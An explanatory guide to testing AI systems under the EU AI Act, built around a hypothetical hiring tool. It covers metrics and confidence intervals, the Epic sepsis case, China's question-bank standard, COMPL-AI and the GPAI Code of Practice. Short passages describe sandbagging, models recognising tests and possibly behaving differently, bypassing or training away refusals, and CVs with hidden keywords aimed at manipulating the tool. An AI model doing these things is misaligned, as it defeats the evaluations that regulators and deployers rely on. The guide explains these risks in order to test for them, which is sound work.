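The Court of Justice held in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. But in April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out in a letter to the Commission's president that the Court had not said whether this interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

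Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and announced the outcome two days later. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records a finding of no maladministration. Anjinho accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that its review of the standards was meaningful, and that it was working to involve civil society more. The decision still encourages the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggests ways to do so, which lends some support to the complainant's view that the process is too closed.

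#### Paying to read the rules

Standards bodies finance themselves partly by selling standards, and EN 18286 is on sale as a download. A small provider has to pay to read the standard that offers the most convenient way to comply with a public law, and so does a rejected applicant who wants to know what the provider should have done. The 2024 judgment weakens this objection for standards already in force. The Commission accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards once their references are in the Official Journal, so since October anyone has been able to ask it for EN 18286. But the Commission reads the judgment as not covering drafts, which a company preparing for December 2027 needs now.

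#### Standards without a pass mark

EN 18286 sets no maximum error rate and no limit on differences between groups. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to concentrate on process, which "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder". Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, said that a company can carry out every prescribed step for detecting and reducing bias and the harm may still be there.

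The case for leaving a pass mark for products out of EN 18286 is much the same as the one Coglianese and Crum make for management rules in general. The standard applies to every sector, and no single error rate would suit both a hiring tool and a system that assists surgeons. It also supports Article 17, which is about how a provider organises its work, so a pass mark for products would not belong in it.

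That defence is convincing for quality management, but much less so for the standards on bias and accuracy, which concern the product itself. The Commission's checklist favours requirements on a product's design and properties over requirements on the maker's competence or resources. But according to Hallensleben, many of those involved prefer standards that describe best practice to ones that set enforceable requirements. Until the standards on bias and accuracy appear, the hiring company has to choose its own limits for error and for differences between groups, and be ready to defend them.

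## Testing a scoring system before release

The hiring company's limits for error and for differences between groups are of little use until it tests the tool against them. The AI Act requires such a test before a high-risk system goes on sale, but lets the provider decide most of what the test involves.

### What the Act asks for

*Article 9* of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. A metric is a quantity to measure, such as the share of qualified applicants the tool selects. The Act doesn't define "probabilistic threshold", but the term most naturally means a limit on how often something may go wrong, such as "the tool may miss at most 20% of qualified applicants".

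Article 15 adds that the system must reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" and keep it throughout its life. The provider must also declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, where the employer can see them (the European Commission's *Article 15* page). The Commission's request for standards defined accuracy more broadly than statistics does, as the system's capability to perform the task it was designed for (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026, *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*). The provider may therefore choose its own metrics, as long as it explains why they are appropriate.

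No article specifies what level of accuracy is appropriate. Work has only just begun on a standard that might help. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, lists 4 August 2026 as the start date for the accuracy part, sixteen months before the high-risk duties apply to recruitment. StandICT.eu's page of the same title describes the planned standard as not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to set a minimum accuracy for hiring tools.

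Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), one of whom works at the Commission's AI Office, write in *MARLA* that there is no consensus on which thresholds for accuracy, bias or robustness amount to compliance in a given context. They expect much of the assessment to rest on expert judgement. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues divide that judgement into four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how and on what data to measure them, and what result counts as a pass. Each choice involves deciding which errors matter, even if the developer simply accepts a software default.

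### Choosing the metrics

A skin cancer app has a claimed accuracy of 99.8% in detecting melanoma. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe that, because melanoma is so rare, a program that always outputs "no melanoma" could be about as accurate across the whole population without finding any cases.

The hiring company has the same problem in a milder form. It assembles 2,000 past applications that it did not use to train the tool, 1,200 from men and 800 from women. A panel of recruiters judges 300 of the men and 200 of the women to be qualified, a quarter of each group. At the threshold of 70, the tool selects 360 men, of whom 252 are qualified, and 184 women, of whom 148 are qualified.

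| | Qualified | Not qualified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 400 | 144 | 544 |
| Rejected | 100 | 1,356 | 1,456 |
| Total | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |

Accuracy in the statistical sense is the share of all decisions that are correct. The tool correctly selects 400 qualified people and correctly rejects 1,356 unqualified people, so its accuracy is 1,756/2,000, or 87.8%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a tool that rejected everybody would score 75%.

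Precision is the share of selected applicants who are qualified, here 400/544, or 73.5%, so roughly one interview in four goes to someone unqualified. Recall is the share of qualified applicants whom the tool selects, here 400/500, or 80%, so the tool turns away 100 qualified people. The employer will care about precision because it pays for the interviews, while a qualified applicant cares about recall.

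The results look different again for men and women separately.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87% | 89% |
| Precision | 70% | 80% |
| Recall | 84% | 74% |
| Selection rate | 30% | 23% |

The tool has higher accuracy and precision for women than for men, but lower recall. One explanation for all of these figures is that it in effect applies a stricter standard to women. It rejects 26% of qualified women but only 16% of qualified men, and it selects 6% of unqualified women but 12% of unqualified men. Because it selects a smaller share of unqualified women, the women it selects are more often qualified. The higher precision for women therefore results from the stricter treatment and does not answer the complaint. With this many applicants, chance alone would rarely produce ten-point gaps in recall or precision.

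Because the same share of men and women is qualified, a better tool could make each kind of error at the same rate for both groups and also be equally precise for both. When the shares differ, no tool that selects both qualified and unqualified people can do this. Suppose 25% of men but only 10% of women were qualified, and a tool selected 80% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified in both groups. Its precision would be 73% for men and 47% for women. To raise precision for women to 73% while keeping recall at 80%, it would have to select only about 3% of unqualified women, compared with 10% of unqualified men. The company would then have to choose between equal error rates and equal precision.

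All these figures are for a threshold of 70, which the employer can change. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen qualified applicant scores higher than a randomly chosen unqualified one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. But AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, and an employer uses only one at a time, so the instructions for use should also give precision and recall at the thresholds employers are likely to set.

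### Balancing the metrics

Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall, so the company has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Suppose its developers offer a stricter version that selects 350 qualified and 60 unqualified people from the same 2,000. It makes 210 errors instead of 244, which raises its accuracy to 89.5%, but it rejects 150 qualified people instead of 100.

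If rejecting a qualified person counts three times as much as holding an unnecessary interview, the original version is better, with a weighted error of 144 + 3 × 100 = 444 against 60 + 3 × 150 = 510 for the stricter one. The weighted errors are equal when the weight is 1.68. Anyone who picks the version with the higher accuracy is using a weight of 1, perhaps without knowing it.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that weighting one harm against another assumes the two can be compared at all, which is controversial when the harms are a patient's death and a less efficient health service. The objection is weaker in hiring, where employers already make this trade-off when they decide how many people to interview. It still applies, because the employer saves the cost of the interview while the applicant misses out on the job.

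Developers often combine precision and recall into a single number, the F1-score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For the hiring tool, it is 76.4% for men and 77.1% for women. The two ten-point gaps are in opposite directions and almost cancel out, so a report containing only F1-scores would not reveal them.

A more general version, the F-score, has a parameter β that gives recall more weight when it is above 1 and less when it is below. With β = 2, the tool scores 81% for men and 75% for women. With β = 0.5, it scores 72% for men and 79% for women, so the choice of β determines which group appears worse off. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that β has a non-linear effect, which makes it hard for a developer to find the right value even if they know how much more recall matters than precision. They say it also makes it hard for an outside checker to infer the developer's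 reasons from β.

Reporting each metric separately, and for each group, is clearer. The technical documentation must already give the system's accuracy for the specific groups on which the provider intends it to be used (the European Commission's *Annex IV* page). With separate reporting, the company still has to make the decision, but does so when it sets a pass mark for each metric.

### Test data and labels

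A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so the company held these 2,000 applications back for testing. Information can still leak from the test set into the training set, and this is easy to miss. If somebody applied for three jobs and two of those applications were in the training data, the third is hardly new to the tool. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe the same problem with several skin images from one patient, where it can be better to split the data by patient than by image. The company should likewise keep all of a person's applications together, in either the training set or the test set.

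The test data must also represent the people and places the tool is intended for. The European Commission's *Article 10* page requires data sets to be "sufficiently representative" and to take account of the particular geographical and functional setting. Testing the tool on applications from Denver would reveal little about how it handles German apprenticeship certificates.

Developers often balance a test set by stratified sampling, which means drawing it so that chosen characteristics appear in fixed proportions. This works well for one or two characteristics. Two sexes, five age bands and four levels of education already make 40 combinations, and 2,000 applications leave an average of 50 for each. Developers may then match each characteristic separately. The totals for women and for people over fifty can look right even when the set contains few women over fifty, and discrimination against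 such a group can go unnoticed.

To compare groups, the company must know who belongs to each one. Sex and age are ordinary personal data, but ethnic origin and health belong to the special categories that EU data protection law generally forbids organisations to process. Article 4a of the AI Act, in the amending text from the Council of the European Union (2026), makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. The provider may use special-category data only if it cannot do this effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must restrict access to the data, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and not share them with other parties. The ban on sharing protects applicants, but it may also prevent an outside tester from repeating the test on the same data.

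#### Labels that copy past decisions

In a test of a hiring tool, "qualified" is a label, meaning the answer the test checks the tool against. Recital 67 of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, extends the duties on data quality to labels. The easiest labels to get are old hiring decisions, but they can hide the bias the company is looking for.

Suppose a panel judges 200 women qualified, but recruiters turned down 50 of them in the past. A tool trained on the recruiters' decisions rejects the same 50 and two more. If the company also uses those decisions as test labels, only 150 of the women count as qualified, and the tool selects 148 of them, a recall of 98.7%. Measured against the panel's judgement, its recall for women is 74%. A larger sample or a better metric would not reveal the mistake, because the test would still rely on the recruiters' decisions.

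Job performance ratings would avoid the recruiters' bias, but supervisors have biases too, and only people who were hired have ratings. A panel that reads the applications afresh is slower and costs more. The company can make the panel more reliable by hiding names, having two members judge each application independently and reporting how often they agree. It could also interview a small random sample of low scorers, because without a check like this nobody learns how the people the tool rejects would have done.

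### How far chance affects the result

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often, so for women it is 23%/30%, or 0.77. It doesn't use labels of who is qualified, so biased labels can't distort it, but it also can't show whether the tool rejected the right people.

A different sample of 2,000 applicants would produce a slightly different ratio. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the company repeated the test many times with new samples and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio.

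For a ratio, the usual method works with logarithms. If a of n people in one group are selected and b of m in the other, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is

√(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/m).

For the hiring tool, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(1/184 − 1/800 + 1/360 − 1/1,200), or about 0.078. Multiplying by 1.96, the factor for 95% intervals, gives 0.153. The lower end of the interval is 0.767 × e^(−0.153), or 0.66, and the upper end is 0.767 × e^(0.153), or 0.89. The whole interval lies below 1, the ratio for equal selection rates, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between men and women.

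Small groups are much harder to judge. German law recognises a third gender entry, "divers". Suppose the company collects 40 more applications from people with this entry, and the tool selects 9. Their selection rate is 22.5% and their impact ratio is 0.75, slightly worse than the women's. But the interval runs from 0.42 to 1.34, so the tool may be selecting these applicants at anywhere from less than half the men's rate to a third above it. At the same selection rates, the company would need about 180 such applicants before the interval excluded 1.

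For metrics without a convenient formula, developers often use bootstrapping. They draw many new samples from the test set, allowing the same application to appear more than once, and see how much the metric varies across them. Like the formula, this captures only random sampling error, so even a narrow interval can be wrong if the test set comes from the wrong population.

### Robustness

A single run also doesn't show how the tool behaves when its input changes slightly. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that tests of AI should require the measured properties to remain stable under controlled variation, rather than require identical outputs every time. The tester fixes the settings for a baseline, then changes conditions in ways that reflect real use and records how much the metrics change.

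The hiring company could rescore the 2,000 applications after saving them in another file format, adding a few spelling mistakes, replacing job titles with synonyms or exchanging male and female first names. None of these changes affects whether somebody can do the job, so the scores should hardly change. The company should compare average scores and also count the people who cross the threshold in either direction. If the new file format lifts 30 applicants above 70 and pushes 30 others below it, the selection rate stays the same, but the outcome changes for 60 people.

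Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, list further checks for Article 15. They distinguish tests, which measure behaviour, from controls, such as having a backup component. The tests include extreme or unusual inputs and deliberately injected faults. For example, the company might switch off the component that reads scanned documents and see whether the tool reports an error or just gives the document a low score, as if it were blank. Article 15 also covers deliberate manipulation, so the test should include CVs with keywords hidden in white text.

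The same list includes calibration, the check that lets an employer read a score of 70 as a 70% chance of doing the job well. Monitoring covers changes in the applicant pool after release.

### Deciding what counts as a pass

The best-known pass mark for hiring is the American four-fifths rule, from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection procedure disadvantages a group. This is a rule of thumb, because under the guidelines a smaller difference can still matter and a larger one may rest on too few people to count as evidence. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes alone, but applicants can still sue. New York City's bias audits also use the impact ratio. EU discrimination law sets no equivalent pass mark.

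The hiring tool's ratio of 0.77 is just below the four-fifths threshold. The interval around it, from 0.66 to 0.89, is entirely below 1, which is convincing evidence that the tool selects women less often than men. But the interval includes 0.8, so the test does not settle whether the true ratio is below the threshold. That would take about 26,000 applicants in the same proportions, if the ratio stayed at 0.77.

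Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask how much of the range of plausible results should lie above the pass mark. The outcome can depend on the answer. The tool fails if the measured ratio must be at least 0.8 or if the whole range must lie above 0.8, but it passes if the company has to act only when the whole range lies below 0.8.

The lenient version favours providers that test on few people. The group of 40 passes it easily because its interval is so wide. The strict version can fail a tool because a group is small, even when the selection rates are equal. Had the tool selected 12 of the 40, matching the men's rate of 30%, the interval would still have reached down to 0.62 and the tool would have failed. For small groups, the sensible result is often "not enough data", followed by a plan to collect more.

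It is even less clear where the pass mark for recall or precision should come from. The company could ask experienced recruiters to judge the same 2,000 applications and compare their errors with the tool's. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that people differ, so the developer must choose between the average person and the best one, and that the right standard depends on the system's role. In their view, a tool that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups has to be better than dermatologists, while one that supplements visits to a general practitioner may not need to be. Similarly, low recall does more damage if the hiring tool alone decides who gets an interview than if it only suggests which files to read first and a recruiter reads them all.

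#### Why the limits come first

Article 9 requires the provider to define its limits before the test. Otherwise, a company could look at the hiring tool's results first, truthfully announce that the tool was more accurate for women than for men, and leave out recall. If the company's dated test plan had limited the gap in recall to five points, the tool would fail with its gap of ten, and the company would have to correct it or explain in writing why it changed the limit.

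A plan also guards against false alarms. If the company uses 95% intervals to compare 20 groups that the tool treats alike, it should expect about one to look different by chance. Judging any single result, whether alarming or reassuring, therefore requires knowing how many comparisons the company made.

No single limit on error rates suits every sector. Bisconti and Galisai propose that general standards define the methods and that separate profiles for each sector set the thresholds. This seems right, but it leaves open who decides how many qualified applicants a hiring tool may miss. Even within hiring, a limit that suits a retailer with thousands of applicants could be useless to a firm that receives 30 applications a year.

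Developers can also meet a fairness target without fixing the problem it is meant to detect. To bring the impact ratio up to 0.8, the tool has to select 192 women instead of 184. If all eight additional women are unqualified, the tool still meets the four-fifths rule, but recall for women stays at 74%. In the United States, the company can't solve this by lowering the cut-off for women, because federal law has forbidden separate cut-off scores by sex in hiring tests since 1991. The company would do better to find out why the tool gives qualified women low scores. For example, it may mark applicants down for career breaks.

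Reusing a test causes a similar problem. If the tool fails, the developers adjust it and test it on the same 2,000 applications again. After enough attempts, a version may pass because it fits the peculiarities of those applications. The company can withhold a second set from the developers until the final test and record every attempt. It should replace that set once the developers have seen the results and acted on them.

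### A sepsis model that did worse than its developer reported

The provider still does all of this testing itself, on data it chose. The best-known example of what can go wrong is a model sold by Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital records software, to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it before any large independent evaluation appeared.

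*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 given in Epic's documentation.

At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18% of the total), and the patient had sepsis in 843 of these. Its precision was therefore 12%. Its recall was 33%, so it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. These figures imply an accuracy of about 80%, compared with 93% for a model that never raised an alert.

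Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed partly over how to label sepsis. Epic had developed the model using billing codes and the time when doctors began treatment, while the researchers used clinical criteria. A model that learns to predict when doctors will act can score well in the developer's test but give doctors little new information. Epic also objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, as it expected customers to do before using it. That is a fair objection to results at one threshold, but the AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

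The study covered a single hospital and could not establish how the model performed elsewhere, but it led to changes in the product. In October 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and that it now recommended hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

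## Testing generative and general-purpose models before release

Epic's sepsis model and the hiring tool both produce a number, so a tester can compare each output with a label and count the errors. Suppose the hiring company adds a large language model to write letters explaining the decision to rejected applicants. Many different letters would be acceptable, so the tester has no single right answer to compare each letter with. The model also picks its words partly at random, so the same application can produce a sound letter one day and a false one the next. A letter can also go wrong in ways nobody anticipated, for instance by inventing a missing qualification or promising an interview next year.

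The company therefore needs a grader to decide which letters are acceptable. This can be a person, a list of forbidden words, a classifier (a model trained to sort texts into categories) or another language model. Graders make mistakes. If 12% of the letters are faulty and the classifier misses a third of those, the measured rate is 8%, and a company with a limit of 10% would pass a feature that should have failed. The company can estimate this error by having people regrade a random sample.

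The maker of the language model can't know everything its customers will build, so its tests cover the model in general. The hiring company still has to test the letters, because its instructions and the job applications it feeds in affect what the model writes.

### Fixed question banks

The simplest test asks the model a fixed set of questions and counts the acceptable responses. China has set exact numbers for this method. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) (GB/T 45654-2025) took effect on 1 November 2025 and applies to generative AI services for the public. It lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable content in sensitive services such as medical information. An appendix describes three question banks.

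| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that may produce risky content | 2,000 | 1,000 graded by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of responses contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses at most 5% |

The first bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the political and discrimination groups, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. All three banks must cover every language and medium the service offers, and the provider must update them at least once a month.

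The limit on refusals stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses too many questions. A model that refused everything would score 100% on the second bank but fail the third. With samples of 300, the model may answer up to 15 questions it should refuse and refuse up to 15 it should answer.

The questions the model should answer include ones about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so the provider can't simply have it avoid politics. But an answer that harms the "national image" counts as a failure on the first question bank. The test therefore partly measures agreement with the state's political line, and a high score is not evidence of safety as EU law uses the word.

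The standard is also less strict than the table suggests. GB/T marks a recommended standard, and only the 90% figure is in its main text. The other numbers are in an appendix that is "for reference". The standard's forerunner, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has the same bank sizes and pass rates, but makes the pass rates requirements. Under the forerunner, a provider submits an assessment report when it files its service with the authorities. The provider may do the assessment itself if the managers responsible for the company, the safety assessment and the legal part of the assessment sign the report.

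A single pass rate for 31 risks can hide a model's complete failure on one of them. If the bank has 2,000 questions and 50 of them concern one risk, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of those 50. A model could fail all 25 and still reach 97.5%. The rate also gives a mild stereotype the same weight as incitement to terrorism. Reporting results for each risk separately would help, although 25 questions are too few for a precise estimate.

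#### COMPL-AI

The EU has no official question bank for language models. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, built an unofficial one from the text of the AI Act. They derived technical requirements from six ethical principles in the Act's recitals, then matched these requirements to benchmarks, which are published sets of tasks with a scoring method. For example, they tested the duty to tell people they are dealing with a machine using 74 scenarios in which the model should deny being human. They tested robustness partly by measuring how much spelling errors, dialect and paraphrase changed a model's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test.

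They ran the suite on 12 models. The smaller ones generally scored poorly on robustness and safety, and almost all had trouble with diversity and fairness. They also found that some of the benchmarks, such as those for privacy, were too simple and brittle to support a conclusion.

Some requirements had no usable test. Guldimann and colleagues found no adequate tool for measuring how well a language model's outputs can be explained, and no benchmark for corrigibility, meaning how easily someone can correct or reverse an outcome. For the requirement that users be able to interpret the output, they instead measured whether a model's confidence is calibrated, as the hiring tool's scores should be. This is useful, but a model can be well calibrated even if nobody understands why it gave a particular answer.

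The project page for *COMPL-AI*, by ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, lists 23 benchmarks. The project rebuilt its suite partly because the old tests were too easy for strong models or may have been in their training data. Scores from the old and new versions are not comparable, even on benchmarks with the same name, in part because the new version grades the model's written answer, while the old one sometimes used the probability the model assigned to each option. A provider that quotes a COMPL-AI score should therefore name the version. The project does not claim to be an official compliance tool.

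### Capability and misuse tests

A question bank can show whether a model refuses to help with a weapon, but not how much help it could give if somebody got round the refusal. Capability tests are meant to measure that. They are especially important for the most capable models, which the AI Act calls general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

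Article 55 requires the providers of such models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which providers may sign as a way of demonstrating compliance. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
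- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

For each of these, the provider defines measurable tiers of capability in advance, including at least one that the model has not reached. It then tests the model, estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in the tests and later improvements in the model. If the risk is not acceptable, the provider must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment. It must also send the AI Office a report with the results and its reasons for proceeding.

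Under the Code, providers should also use outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the provider has searched early and found nobody qualified. The suggested minimum for most evaluations is 20 business days. Evaluators should get "adequate" access, which may include a version of the model without its usual safeguards, but the Code does not specify how much access is adequate in a given case.

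#### Getting the model to do its best

A weak result may mean that the model lacks an ability or that the tester failed to bring it out. Testers can bring out abilities, a process called elicitation, by improving the prompts, giving the model tools such as a web browser, allowing more computing time or training it further on the task. The Code requires testers to elicit abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could. They must also guard against sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability during a test.

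Test scores also depend on how successes are counted. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of eight developers, records "pass@5" scores in some tests on weapons. Pass@5 counts a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in 20% of single attempts would have a pass@5 score of 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, if its attempts were independent. The higher figure is the better guide to misuse if an attacker can easily tell which attempt worked. The company should use the single-attempt rate for the rejection letters, because each applicant receives only one.

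#### Who decides what is acceptable

The Code's weak point is that the provider sets the tiers, runs most of the tests and judges the result. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that three organisations, joined by members of the European Parliament and researchers, objected in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They called on the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including evaluation results. In November 2026, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessments after recent safety incidents.

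The usual argument for management rules, that providers know their own products best, is also made for the Code. A provider also has to put its criteria and reasons in writing, which gives the AI Office specific claims to challenge. This works only if the AI Office has staff who can repeat the tests or at least examine them closely.

American state law requires less. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of the assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. The law does not prescribe particular tests or a pass mark, so a developer can set lenient thresholds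 and comply by following them. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow California's approach closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws also require developers to report incidents.

#### A government test of a frontier model

Government institutes test some frontier models before or around their release, by agreement with the developers. The main ones are the UK AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST in the United States. They concentrate on abilities that matter for national security, such as hacking and biology, and on how well the models' safeguards work.

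In April 2026, the UK institute reported on its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. One was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. No model the institute had tested before had completed it.

The simulated network had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result does not show that it could take over a well-defended company. With only ten attempts, the 95% interval for the success rate is also wide, from about 7% to 65%. Even the lower end would be worrying, because an attacker can try again. Anthropic had already decided, after its own tests, not to release the model to the general public. It gave access to selected organisations for defensive security work.

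### Adversarial testing

In adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model break its rules so that the developer can fix the failures they find before release. Testers look where they expect the model to be weak, so their success rate is a poor estimate of how often it fails in ordinary use. If 40 of 1,000 attempts succeed, that does not mean 4% of normal conversations will go wrong.

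The Code requires providers to test their safeguards in this way when the decision to release depends on them. The tests include attempts to overcome the model's refusals through prompting and to remove them by further training. Developers often protect a model with several layers, such as a trained refusal and a separate filter on the output. Testing the layers separately and together shows whether the model would still be safe if one failed.

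A report that testers "found no serious problems" is of little use without an account of what they tried. The hiring company could list five kinds of harmful letter, the four languages it supports, and two sources of trouble: careless recruiters, and applicants who try to manipulate the model through their CVs. If testers tried 30 of the 40 possible combinations, the company can report 75% coverage and name the ten that remain. It should also report how many attempts the testers made in each combination, how long they spent, how skilled they were and what access they had. Because the percentage refers only to the company's own list, the Code also calls for open-ended testing to look for behaviour that isn't on it.

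The Code makes the provider's report easier to check by requiring at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five examples are enough to reveal a badly designed task or a careless grader, but far too few to confirm a failure rate.

### No failures in 1,000 trials

Suppose the hiring company generates 1,000 letters from realistic applications and finds no faulty ones. If the true rate of faulty letters is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. At a true rate of 0.3%, the chance is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The company can therefore rule out rates above roughly 0.3% with 95% confidence, but a true rate of 0.1% would still produce no faulty letters in more than a third of such tests.

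The upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*. At a rate of 0.3%, 10 million letters would include 30,000 faulty ones. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the company would need about 3 million trials without a failure, and a person or an automated grader would have to check them all.

The calculation also assumes that the grader catches every faulty letter. If the grader catches only 60% of them, the bound rises from 0.3% to 0.5%. Repeating prompts also weakens the result. A tester who runs 100 applications ten times each has 1,000 letters but only 100 different situations. As many as 3% of applications could be of a kind that leads to faulty letters, and the test could still have included none of them.

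Most importantly, the test inputs must resemble real ones. Testing a system on a thousand tidy English applications gives no bound on its failure rate for badly scanned Turkish ones. The bound gives even less protection against people trying to cause a failure, because they don't choose their inputs at random and can keep trying. If each independent attempt to bypass a safeguard had a 0.1% chance of success, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

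### Leaked questions, missing subjects and recognised tests

All of this assumes that the questions are new to the model. Developers train language models on huge collections of text, often from the internet, which can include published test questions. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found signs that many leading models had memorised items from two well-known mathematics tests. Developers can also expose a model to test questions on purpose. The Chinese standard suggests that they improve a model with a bank of risky questions and then retest it. A provider that used the same questions for its final assessment would be testing the model on its training material.

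The usual remedy, as with the scoring tool, is a test set that the developers have not seen. The Code supports this by forbidding providers to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' tests without the evaluators' permission. When the questions are secret, however, other researchers can't check whether they are any good. Evaluators can reduce this problem by publishing a few examples and the grading rules, and by releasing old questions once they have replaced them.

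New questions help only if they cover the right subjects. Prandi and colleagues had a language model sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the Code, after checking its judgement against a human-labelled sample. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research on its own.

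This is strong evidence that a provider can't meet the Code with popular benchmarks alone, but weaker evidence about what the leading developers do. The six benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning and bias, and Prandi and colleagues left out a specialised biosecurity test that their survey found OpenAI and Anthropic using. They also cite research suggesting that high scores on safety benchmarks often reflect a model's general ability. If so, a developer could report progress on safety when its model had only become better at answering questions.

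Models can also sometimes tell when somebody is testing them. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked them which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but one that did could pass every test and still fail in use, and running more trials would not reveal this. The Code lists the ability to recognise an evaluation among the possible sources of systemic risk.

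Testers respond by making their scenarios more realistic. The hiring company could use real applications, with the applicants' permission and without their names, and run them through the finished product with its normal instructions and tools. Evaluators of frontier models can also compare a model's behaviour in obvious tests with its behaviour in close imitations of real work, and check the reasoning that some models write out for suggestions that the scenario is a test. Realistic scenarios are harder for models to recognise as tests, but they may become less convincing as models improve.

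The remaining uncertainty is a reason to release a model in stages. The Code's examples are limiting access to vetted users, widening it as monitoring results come in, and holding back the model's parameters at first. The hiring company could start with one employer and have a recruiter read every letter before it goes out. This would test the model on real inputs and let the company stop after the first faulty letter. But early users may not be typical, and vetted ones are the least likely to attack the model, so each widening of access needs its own check. Staging also works only while the provider controls access, because anyone can keep a copy of published parameters, and the provider can't withdraw those copies if a later test goes badly.

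## Preparing the technical file and the conformity assessment

After the hiring company finishes its tests, it has to present the results so that someone who was not there can judge them. Under the AI Act, it does this in a technical file, which documents how a provider built and tested a system and why the system meets the requirements. The provider must keep the file for ten years after the system goes on sale.

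Annex IV of the Act, on the European Commission's website, lists the minimum contents. The table gives examples for the hiring tool.

| Part of the file | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | The tool scores job applications from 0 to 100 to help recruiters choose whom to interview |
| Design choices | What the model optimises for, and why the developers left out postal codes |
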